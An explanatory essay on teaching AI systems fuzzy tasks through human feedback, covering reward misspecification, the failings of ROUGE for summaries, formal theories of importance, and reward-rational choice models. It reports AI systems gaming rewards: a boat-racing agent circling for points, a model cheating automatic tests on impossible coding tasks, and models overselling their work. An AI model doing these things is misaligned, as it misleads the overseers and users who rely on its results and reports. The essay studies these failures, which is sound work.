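# Why tasks without a formal specification are taught through human feedback

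## Fuzzy tasks and the argument for human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers ask people what they want, for example by collecting demonstrations of the task or verdicts on which of two attempts is better, and train the system on the answers instead of starting from a rule that scores its behaviour. The methods suit tasks whose results people can judge even though nobody can put the standard into a formula, such as writing a good summary of an article. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) made the general case for these methods in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, which proposed a contest in the video game Minecraft. They argued that feedback widens the "communication channel" through which designers convey their intentions to a machine.

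### Agents, policies and rewards

A household robot that vacuums the living room is what machine learning calls an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses each action, such as turning left when a sensor detects a wall. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns its policy by trial and error instead of having it written by hand. This requires a reward function, a rule that scores what the robot does with a number. If the manufacturer awards one point for each gram of dust the robot picks up, training adjusts the policy in whatever way earns more points.

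Suppose a robot vacuum earns one point for each gram of dust it collects. This rule is a formal specification, because a computer can apply it to any outcome without asking a person. But the owner wants a clean room, and the robot can earn extra points by tipping its dustbin onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dust again. Dust collected is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The manufacturer could easily fix this proxy by scoring the dust left on the floor at the end of the day instead. It is harder to specify a task like making the room look welcoming before guests arrive. Hardly anyone could write a rule for how welcoming a room looks, though most people could pick the more welcoming of two photographs.

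### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The two kinds of request are usually called "crisp" and "fuzzy". In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI systems, Jan Leike (2024) spoke of "fuzzy tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples included deciding which of two assistant replies is less offensive and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. That November, he wrote an essay about the distinction in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

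*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows Leike in treating crisp and fuzzy as the ends of a spectrum. At the crisp end, the criteria for success are clear and experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. At the fuzzy end, it is hard to say what makes a result good, and reasonable experts may differ. Plenty of work that looks crisp involves fuzzy decisions. When one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, for instance, a person or system has to decide which behaviours to look for and what a given transcript means.

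"Fuzzy" covers at least three difficulties, and the case for human feedback is much stronger for some than for others. One is that nobody can state the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of telling whether an image contains a bus. People do this instantly and agree with one another, but no one can specify in terms of pixels what makes the answer right. The task is therefore fuzzy by Bowkis and colleagues' definition, but it is still easy to supervise. The case for human feedback is strongest here, because people know the right answer even though they can't write a formula for it.

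*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) separates two sources of disagreement among experts. A task can be ambiguous, meaning it leaves out information that a reader would need to settle on one interpretation, or vague, meaning it leaves the boundary of a category unclear. Two people who grade a remark for offensiveness may picture different audiences, or picture the same audience but set different thresholds for what counts as offensive. Either way, an item can have more than one correct response, and hiring more graders will not produce a single answer. Learning from feedback does not remove this problem. Shah and colleagues suggest training recommender systems to promote content that people predict would improve a user's well-being, but they concede in a footnote that this would only match some particular person's predictions, so someone still has to choose whose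 predictions to use.

Some results are hard to judge even when the criterion is clear. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, and everybody knows what it would mean for it to be healthy, but finding out whether it is would take years. So Wei lists agreement on what counts as a good solution separately from how fast a solution can be checked and how closely the check tracks real quality. *Benchmarking real work* similarly distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is known but whose success is hard to confirm.

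*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes work that is too difficult for any human to judge from work that an expert could judge well, but not at the speed and volume at which a model produces it. Money and more efficient methods can solve the second problem, but they may not solve the first.

Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for a task without clear criteria on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Random errors tend to cancel out across enough graders, but if most graders err in the same direction, a larger panel is only more confident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light travelled. A large majority of experts polled in 1880 would have said that it existed.

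### The argument in four premises

Shah and colleagues make their case in running prose. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. In realistic settings, a reward function that someone writes by hand is at best a rough proxy for what the designer wants.
2. Optimising a proxy can defeat the intention behind it.
3. For many useful tasks, nobody has a better formula to put in the proxy's place.
4. People can nonetheless judge attempts at these tasks, or demonstrate how to do them.

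The conclusion is that the system should learn from people what it is supposed to do.

By 2021, reinforcement learning had produced agents that played Go, Dota and StarCraft at a very high level. These successes may seem to conflict with the first premise, but Shah and colleagues reply that each came in a domain with a well-defined reward that a program could compute. Most work, unlike a game, does not come with a definition of success.

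The standard illustration of the second premise is also a game, one whose score did not match its apparent aim. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei recount in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

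DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Points for targets were meant to lead the boat around the course, but they made circling the best policy. The boat learned that policy correctly, and a more capable agent would have circled too. Ten years on, the pattern persists in far stronger systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, faced coding tasks that were impossible to complete and tried to cheat the automatic tests 45 per cent of the time.

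*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves a theorem about how general this danger is. A proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that picks actions with certain probabilities, then two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Roughly, this is because expected reward is a weighted sum over how often the agent ends up in each situation, so two different rewards increase in different directions, and from most starting points some change of policy raises one while lowering the other.

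The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. For deterministic policies, or for a finite set of stochastic ones, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Clark and Amodei themselves remark that imperfect proxies often work well. The second premise therefore holds only with the word "can" in it, and how soon a given proxy fails has to be measured.

Ye and Benton measured this for creative writing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. When the small model's own grades served as the reward, the expert's score rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even when training was stopped at the peak, the proxy produced only 8 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the expert's own scores. In a second setting, where Claude Haiku 4.5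 drafted plans for research experiments, the figure was 39 per cent. In both cases the proxy was a model's judgement rather than a hand-written formula. This is a problem for the 2021 argument, because a reward learned from people is also a proxy, and the second premise applies to it equally.

### A reward as evidence

According to Shah and colleagues, the root problem is that training treats a reward function as "the single source of truth" about the best behaviour in every possible circumstance. Designers, however, write a reward with particular circumstances in mind. The CoastRunners score made sense for boats that were racing, but nobody had considered a boat in a lagoon. The scoring rule still produced a score there, and training used it like any other.

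Their alternative is to treat the reward function as evidence of what the designers want, which may be flawed or incomplete. The difference matters once the agent has a second piece of evidence, such as a recording of a person steering the CoastRunners boat across the finish line. If the score defines success, the recording is at most a hint about how to collect points, and a poor one, since circling collects more. If the score is only evidence, the agent has to look for an aim that explains both the scoring rule and the recording. Winning the race would explain both, whereas circling in the lagoon wouldn't explain the recording. Clark and Amodei had already proposed demonstrations as a remedy in 2016, and thought that even a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the boat from circling.

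In a newsletter summary of the 2021 paper, Shah connects this diagnosis to *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors. On this account, today's AI systems work as if the objective a designer wrote down were beyond doubt, although it is usually wrong, and the solution is a system that keeps learning its objective from people.

Shah and colleagues use "feedback" to mean any information about the designer's intent, whereas in ordinary speech it suggests a correction after the event. Their definition includes demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, and the state in which people have left the world around them. It also includes reward functions, so the proposal allows designers to use formulas but asks them to stop relying on a formula alone.

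In a second example from the paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, without realising that she then couldn't pay the rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, and might refuse. Presumably an AI assistant should do something similar. Shah and colleagues called the scenario futuristic in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Shah and colleagues assert, without much elaboration, that nobody can specify in advance every situation in which an assistant should hold off. Suppose the rule is "Ask before any purchase that leaves less than a month's rent in the account." It would interrupt Alice needlessly if her salary arrives tomorrow or if she owns her home. It would miss the case where she can afford the necklace but has forgotten that she ordered the same one last week, and it doesn't cover a request to cancel her health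 insurance or to send an angry letter to her employer. The rule fails because what matters is whether the instruction matches what Alice would want if she had the relevant facts in view. That depends on her circumstances and on what she knows, and a mismatch can arise in as many ways as there are things to ask for. Instead of a list of situations, they propose a standard: the assistant should check with the user whenever a human in its place would do so. No one can write this standard as a formula either, but people can give any number of examples of it.

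### Which premises could fail

The third premise concerns what people have managed to formalise so far, so it can stop being true for one task after another. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a passage in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Karpathy added at the time that no one had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning working on a language model in an open domain at production scale. Since then, as Ye and Benton describe, training on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes, has brought large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. There is still no such check for jokes. Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for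 a program. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) looks back on the Minecraft contest, which also raised the question of whether someone could write the reward by hand after all.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and code, computers can grade answers to hard problems. The answer bears on the third premise. She also asks how much improvement in such areas carries over to others, which raises a separate possible objection to the argument. If a model trained only on proofs and programs also became good at advising Alice, there would be little need to collect feedback on giving advice, even though all four premises could still be true.

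The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. It plainly holds for the bus example, but it is by definition doubtful for any fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Leike said in his 2024 talk that developers could still pay people to answer the questions he cared about, but that eventually they would not be able to. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in early 2026, he reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team's research on supervision had concentrated on them for much of 2025. The premise is also needed exactly where automatic checks are missing, which is where models are most likely to try to please the grader. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current models oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check.

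The four premises don't establish that a machine can learn the standard for a task from a feasible number of human judgements, even if people can judge the task. Shah and colleagues explain why the early evidence on this was weaker than it looked. Researchers had usually tested feedback methods on benchmarks built for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment itself reveals the goal. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, reach high scores. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent whose learned reward had been replaced by a constant got about a third of the way to expert performance, because merely staying upright earns most of the points. A convincing test needs an environment in which many goals are possible and only the feedback identifies the right one.

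Such a test needs human graders too. Shah and colleagues observe that any other measure of success would probably require a formal specification, which the task lacks. They call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" and admit that graders may overlook what matters or give weight to what does not. This is a slight problem for the argument, because the people who judge whether feedback worked are the same sort of people who supplied it, and an error common to both groups would not show up in the scores. Leike mentions two ways to address this. One is to wait for an outcome that settles the matter, as when someone runs a piece of code, and the other is to pay a more knowledgeable expert to check the first group's answers. He expects both to stop working as tasks get harder, because some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for and at some point there is no better expert to hire.

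## Why no formula captures a good summary

Shah and colleagues' first example of a task that is hard to formalise is summarising an article. They argue that a good summary depends on knowing which details are most important, and that this varies too much with context to put into a formula. By 2021 researchers had been looking for such a formula for decades, and their attempts are a fair test of the claim.

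### Readers and purposes

Suppose a newspaper reports that a drug company has halted a trial of a heart medicine after two patients died. The reporter adds that both patients had kidney disease, that the company expected the drug to bring in half of next year's revenue, and that a regulator will review the data in March. A doctor with patients in the trial needs to know about the deaths and the kidney disease so that she can check her patients' records. A shareholder doesn't need to know about the kidney disease but wants the revenue figure and the review date. If the doctor already heard about the deaths on the radio that morning, a one-sentence summary about them is useless to her.

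In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) argued that what a summary should contain depends on the situation in which people will use it, who will read it, and what they will use it for. One reader wants to decide whether to open the full document, another wants to avoid opening it, and a third has already read it and needs a reminder. She dismissed the idea of a general-purpose summary as an illusion. Even a plain condensation of the source rests on the unstated assumption that its readers know as much about the subject as the original's readers.

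To write a rule for each combination of these factors, a programmer would have to define them all, and Sparck Jones thought that they were very hard to define precisely enough to guide a program. She added that people write summaries for future uses that nobody can fully foresee, so some judgement is needed even after a careful analysis. Purpose was the most important factor in her scheme, but *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) found that researchers had still given it little attention two decades later.

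She therefore thought that nobody can tell whether a summary is good without knowing what it is for. If a service sends public librarians summaries of book reviews, the proper test is whether they buy the same books they would have bought after reading the full reviews. This test is sensible, but it requires librarians to take part, and a developer comparing fifty versions of a program wants a score that a computer can produce.

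### Counting shared words

The standard score is ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. ROUGE compares a candidate summary with a reference, a summary of the same article that a person has written. The simplest version, ROUGE-1 recall, takes three steps:

1. Count the words in the reference.
2. Count how many of them also occur in the candidate. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts.
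3. Divide the second number by the first.

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Researchers often combine recall with precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, so that a program cannot raise its score just by writing more.

If the reference is "The trial was stopped because two patients died", the summary "The trial was stopped because two patients recovered" is false, but it shares seven of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 7/8. The true summary "Deaths ended the study early" shares only "the" and gets 1/8. Other versions of ROUGE also score the false summary higher. It contains six of the reference's seven word pairs, while the true one contains none, and ROUGE-L recall is again 7/8 against 1/8. ROUGE gives "died", the most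 important word in the reference, the same weight as "was".

A second reference helps, but not enough in this case. Suppose another person writes "The study ended early after two deaths". Against this reference, the true summary matches five words out of seven and the false one matches two. But the false summary still scores higher overall, whether we average each summary's two results or take the higher one.

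ROUGE is also not purely a formula. A computer does the counting, but a person must first decide what matters in each article and write a reference summary. The reference works like the answer key that, as Wei points out, makes a mathematics problem easy to check. But a mathematics problem usually has one answer, while a summary that suits the doctor perfectly would score low against a reference written for the shareholder.

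Reference summaries can also be bad. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the scores researchers used for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the references are bullet points published with the articles. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news. Experts gave this reference 2.3 out of 5 for relevance, but a program that reproduced the invitation would have gained points.

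### How well the scores track human ratings

None of this would matter much if ROUGE scores usually matched people's judgements. Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 automatic scores on the summaries that 16 systems produced for 100 articles. Experts rated each summary for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The team then ranked the systems by each automatic score and by the experts' ratings, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Some of their results follow, with summary length included for comparison.

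| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 put about seven in ten pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did, compared with five in ten by chance. That result used eleven references for each article, and few projects have that many. BERTScore was meant to handle synonyms by using a neural network to match words by meaning, but it barely improved on ROUGE-1 for relevance. CHRF, which counts shared strings of characters, did best on relevance.

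The length of a summary predicted the experts' ratings for consistency much better than ROUGE-L did. A measure of how much text a system had copied from the article in long runs did better still, at 0.65, probably because copied sentences seldom misstate the facts. Such a measure can predict ratings for accuracy without checking any facts, and it would not detect a system that had learned to copy true sentences into a misleading order. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns more generally that a score may correlate highly with human ratings of some quality and still fail to measure it.

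These correlations also make the scores look more reliable than they are, because they cover systems of very different quality. Developers usually want to know which of two similar systems is better. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores were close together, as they commonly are in practice. For those pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was near zero.

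*References Matter* (2025) compared several of these scores with human ratings of individual summaries and found correlations that ranged from weak to none. The correlations were generally lower for summaries written by language models than for those from the older systems in Fabbri and colleagues' collection. Earlier work had already found that the scores agree less with people as summaries get better. This happens because a score based on shared words can identify a summary that misses the article's subject, but is less able to rank two competent summaries that differ in what they leave out.

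### Training a summariser on ROUGE

A score that is only roughly right may be good enough for comparing finished systems, but it is riskier as a reward function, which is how OpenAI used the CoastRunners score. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a neural network to imitate human summaries by predicting each next word. During reinforcement learning, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most likely next word and the other by sampling words according to their probabilities. Training made the sampled summary's words more likely if it got the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it got the lower one.

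They also trained a third version on both objectives at once. To compare the three, they took 100 test articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
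| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE alone had the highest scores on both measures and the lowest ratings from people. Its summaries tended to break into fragments towards the end. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began well but finished "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the one from the network that had only imitated people scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

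People rated the version trained on both ROUGE and imitation slightly above the one trained on imitation alone, so ROUGE did some good. The imitation objective limited its harm by rewarding the network for writing as people write. In the terms of the 2021 argument, ROUGE was useful as one piece of evidence about what readers want, but harmful when used alone. The researchers who trained a summariser on human comparisons in 2020 also tried optimising ROUGE, as a check on their method. Today's language models can summarise an article on request without any training on ROUGE.

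### A theory of importance

ROUGE was never a theory of what makes a summary good, so its failures may only mean that nobody had tried hard enough to write one. Peyrard (2018) tried in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*. He criticized the field for collecting signals that correlate with importance, such as how often a topic recurs, without ever defining importance itself.

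Peyrard treats a text as a collection of semantic units, which are atomic pieces of information such as "two patients died". Each text spreads its content over these units in certain proportions. Write S(u) for the share of the summary that goes to unit u, D(u) for its share of the source document, and K(u) for its share of what the reader already knows. He then defines three quantities, each a sum over all units:

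- Redundancy = H_max − H(S), where H(S) = −Σ S(u) log S(u) is the entropy of the summary and H_max is the highest value entropy can take. Redundancy is low when the summary gives equal space to many different units, and high when it keeps repeating a few.
- Relevance = Σ S(u) log D(u). This is high when the summary concentrates on what the source dwells on.
- Informativeness = −Σ S(u) log K(u). This is high when the summary concentrates on what the reader does not know.

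To combine them, Peyrard sets conditions that any measure of a unit's importance should meet. If two units are equally prominent in the source, the less familiar one should matter more. If they are equally familiar, the more prominent one should. Importance should also preserve a rule from information theory by which amounts of information add up, and the importance of all units should sum to one. He proves that only one family of formulas meets these conditions:

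Importance(u) = (1/C) × D(u)^α / K(u)^β

Here α and β are the weights on relevance and informativeness, and C makes the total one. The best summary is the one whose proportions are closest to this target. Finding it amounts to maximising α × relevance + β × informativeness − redundancy.

Unlike ROUGE with a single reference, the theory can handle both the doctor and the shareholder. Suppose the article about the trial has only three units, with half its content on the deaths and a quarter each on the kidney disease and the company's revenue. The values of K below are invented, and α and β are both 1.

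| Reader | Deaths (D = 0.50) | Kidney disease (D = 0.25) | Revenue (D = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | K = 0.20, importance 0.60 | K = 0.20, importance 0.30 | K = 0.60, importance 0.10 |
| Shareholder | K = 0.20, importance 0.60 | K = 0.60, importance 0.10 | K = 0.20, importance 0.30 |
| Doctor who has heard about the deaths | K = 0.64, importance 0.10 | K = 0.04, importance 0.80 | K = 0.32, importance 0.10 |

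The formula gives the desired results only because someone chose values of K that produce them. The doctor's K for revenue is high because she has no use for the figure, even though she has never seen it. Peyrard allows this, saying that one can model a reader's preferences by giving low values to whatever interests them. K therefore has to cover much more than knowledge, including the reader's interests and the question they want answered, which are most of what Sparck Jones meant by purpose. The formula specifies how to use a description of the reader, but not how to obtain one.

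The simplest way Peyrard suggests to describe a reader's knowledge is to give the same value to everything the reader knows and zero to everything else. Taken literally, this makes the formula divide by zero, so every unknown fact becomes infinitely important. To rank the unknown facts, someone has to decide how unfamiliar each one is.

Peyrard's experiments illustrate the gap. He used words as a crude substitute for semantic units and compared the formula's scores with those that human assessors had given to summaries from more than fifty systems in each of two years. In one task, systems summarised a set of news articles from scratch. Peyrard gave every word in the articles the same K, which left the ranking of the words unchanged, so the formula in effect took no account of the reader. Its agreement with the assessors, measured by tau, was 0.29, against 0.23 for the best rival score. In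 the other task, readers had already seen ten earlier articles, so K could reflect something they knew. The formula's tau was 0.21 there, and its lead over the best rival shrank to less than 0.01. Peyrard calls the results promising but says that he chose K "rather arbitrarily".

Peyrard's formula also leaves semantic units unspecified. Peyrard concedes that words and phrases are neither atomic nor independent, so they don't qualify. If words are the units, "the drug helped the men and harmed the women" and "the drug harmed the men and helped the women" contain exactly the same units in the same proportions, despite their opposite meanings. A list of true semantic units would solve this, but nobody has one.

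*An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) is another formal attempt that reached a similar conclusion. Its example is a weather report that lists high winds, heavy rain, low visibility, a high UV index and a typhoon. Most of this is superfluous because a typhoon brings wind and rain, and a program could work that out from how often they occur together. But the paper notes that likelihood is not enough and that a summariser must also account for how important each item is. Importance presumably depends on the reader, since a sailor and a sunbather would want different weights.

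Peyrard proposes filling the gap by learning K from data, searching for the values of K, α and β that make the formula agree best with human judgements. Pooling many people's judgements would give a general K, while using one person's would give a personal K. This is learning from human feedback, so the most developed formal theory of summarising still relies on human judgements, though its structure might reduce how many are needed.

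### How far readers agree

All this assumes that there is a standard to learn. If readers of the same article disagreed completely about what belonged in the summary, human feedback would work no better than a formula. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy found low agreement between people in data from a 2001 evaluation of summarising systems. They concluded that a test needs more reference summaries.

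*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) uses the differences between people's summaries to score new ones. Several people summarise the same set of articles, and annotators look for content that recurs in different words. In one example, six people summarised articles about José Ignacio López, an executive whose move from General Motors to Volkswagen led to accusations of industrial espionage. All six reported that he had changed companies, but only three said that this happened in March 1993, so the first fact gets a weight of 6 and the second a weight of 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for that number of facts.

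The method takes its name from the shape of the results. Each set of summaries has a few facts at the top that everyone includes, and a very large number at the bottom that only one person includes. This shape also explains how different summaries can be equally good. If two facts have the highest weight, four have the next highest, and a summary has room for four facts, then a perfect summary includes both of the top facts and any two of the next four, which gives six possible combinations.

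When a summary is scored against a single reference, the score depends heavily on who wrote the reference. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries of each of three sets of articles, and scored some of them against the rest. The same summary scored anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose summary was the only reference. Comparisons between two summaries led to the wrong conclusion 35 per cent of the time with one reference, and 10 per cent of the time with five. Nenkova and colleagues recommend using four or five, so there is a stable standard for these articles, but it takes several people's summaries to find it. They also don't define their units of content formally, and instead give annotators a procedure for judging when two summaries express the same content.

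Agreement also varies by field. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 18 experts in four areas to rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions, such as which treatment a study had tested. The average correlation between two experts was 0.60 for summaries of meetings, 0.46 for medical trials, 0.26 for surveys of related work in computational linguistics papers, and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Five astrophysicists rated how important it was to mention the broader context of a study. Two gave it the lowest mark because they imagined a reader who knew the field and could fill in the context. Two others gave it 3, and one gave it 4. Some of this disagreement was about what the reader already knew, and telling the experts who the summary was for would probably have reduced it.

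The same study measured what 13 language models treat as important. The newest was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The researchers had each model summarise a document in 200 words, then in 100, and so on down to 10, and recorded which questions could still be answered from each summary. The information left in the shortest summary counted as most important. Each model was extremely consistent from one run to the next, and different models agreed with one another fairly well, but their priorities correlated only weakly with those of the experts, at 0.24 on average. For example, the models tended to drop the statistical results of a trial early, while all three physicians gave these results the highest possible mark, explaining that doctors look for them.

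The figure of 0.24 is imperfect evidence, because the experts were rating questions and might have chosen differently if they had been writing summaries. In astrophysics, they also disagreed so much that no model could have matched all of them. But correlations were weak even in the fields where the experts agreed. Training on large amounts of text therefore gives a model a stable sense of what matters, which may differ from the reader's, so more information from the reader would still be useful.

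### Tacit knowledge and open texture

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. In his best-known example, almost anyone can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others, but hardly anyone can say how. He also described a police method for getting at this knowledge, in which a witness picks the noses, mouths and other features that match from a collection of pictures. By choosing among examples, the witness communicates what they could not have put into words. Asking someone which of two summaries is better works in much the same way, because it lets them apply a standard they cannot write down.

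The physicians could explain why they wanted the statistics, so some of what makes a summary good can be stated. They could not easily say how much space the statistics deserve compared with the side effects, for every trial and every kind of reader. Language models show a similar gap. When the researchers asked them to rate the importance of each question, the ratings correlated with the models' own summaries at only 0.33 on average. According to *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asking a model which standard it follows does not reveal the answer.

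However, Polanyi's point does not prove that a rule will never be written down just because skilled people cannot state it. In another of his examples, cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they are leaning. Few cyclists know this, and knowing it would not teach anyone to ride, but physicists did write the formula down. Polanyi's argument alone therefore does not rule out a formula for a good summary that nobody has found yet.

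Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, gave a different reason for doubt in his essay *Verifiability* (1945). He held that most everyday concepts have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, cases can arise that nobody foresaw. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat, and then grows to a gigantic size. No rule settles whether it is still a cat, because nobody needed one. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which a more exact definition can fix. A more exact definition of "cat" would cover the giant, but other unforeseen cases could still arise.

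It is also hard to write a rule for summaries that covers every case. "Report the main result of the trial" fails when an article announces that the researchers made up the result. An exception for fraud would not cover a genuine result that a larger trial has overturned, or one that a court has ordered the newspaper not to repeat. An editor can say what each summary should contain once the case has come up.

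Waismann's argument is harder to answer than Polanyi's, but it also applies to any system that has finished learning. Neither a written rule nor a network trained on last year's judgements was made with the gigantic cat in mind. The network may or may not generalise sensibly to new cases. Feedback can be collected again, and Shah and colleagues say one of its advantages is that the training signal can change as people's understanding of the task changes.

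### A trained network as a formula

One objection to this argument is that a neural network is itself a formula, made up of a long list of numbers and some fixed arithmetic. Engineers can train a reward model, which is such a network, on human judgements of summaries, and a computer can then apply it to any summary without asking anyone. If the model predicts people's judgements well, the claim that no formula can capture a good summary is false.

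The objection is right that a network is a computation, and this refutes the claim that the quality of a summary is impossible to compute. But Shah and colleagues' argument needs only the weaker claim that people cannot write the rule before collecting examples or judgements for the machine to learn from. They can sound as if they hold the stronger claim when they say that the matter is "not amenable to formalization", but in the next sentence they cite a counterexample to it, a neural network that learned to summarise from human summaries and comparisons.

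Nobody could have arrived at the trained network's numbers without the human judgements. An objector could point out that printing those numbers after training would put the rule in writing, but the printout would not replace the feedback needed to find them.

Some methods of judging summaries are partly written and partly learned. In Peyrard's theory with a fitted K, a person writes the structure and other people's judgements supply the values. A language model that grades summaries against written criteria also combines the two, since people write the criteria but the model learns how to apply them in training. These methods differ in how much of the standard someone could state and how much had to come from examples.

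Because nobody wrote the reward model's rule, its errors are harder to predict than ROUGE's. Anyone who reads the definition of ROUGE can see that "recovered" will score as well as any other wrong word in place of "died", and why. A reward model might get this pair right but fail on another that no one has thought to try, and reading its parameters would not reveal which. Engineers have to find such errors by testing the model on summaries and asking people about the results.

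## How feedback tells an agent what its designer wants

When an editor picks the better of two summaries, the choice is evidence of a standard the editor has not written down. To use that evidence, engineers need a rule connecting what people do with what they want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one rule for many kinds of feedback. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice among several options, where the person picked one that was good, though perhaps not the best, by the standard they had in mind.

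### The choice model

The probability that a person who wants r picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′)), where R(c) is the expected value of r(ξ) when ξ follows ψ(c).

The symbols mean the following:

- C is the set of options, c is the one the person picks, and the sum Σ runs over every option c′ in C, so that the probabilities add up to one.
- ξ is a trajectory, one complete course of behaviour, such as a robot's route across a room or the text of a summary.
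- r is the reward function the person has in mind, which gives each trajectory a number. The agent does not know it.
- ψ is the grounding function, which translates an option into the behaviour it implies. The sentence "avoid the rug" is not a route and has no reward of its own, so ψ maps it to all the routes that stay off the rug, and R(c) is their average reward.
- β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With β = 1, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

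Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential by assuming only that people's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The formula gives the probabilities with the highest entropy consistent with that assumption, which are the ones that add no further assumptions. The size of the shortfall determines β.

Different kinds of feedback correspond to different choices of C and ψ. Take a robot that has to cross a living room with a rug in it. In a comparison, the robot shows a person two routes and asks which is better. C contains just those two routes, ψ leaves them as they are, and the formula reduces to

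P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)))).

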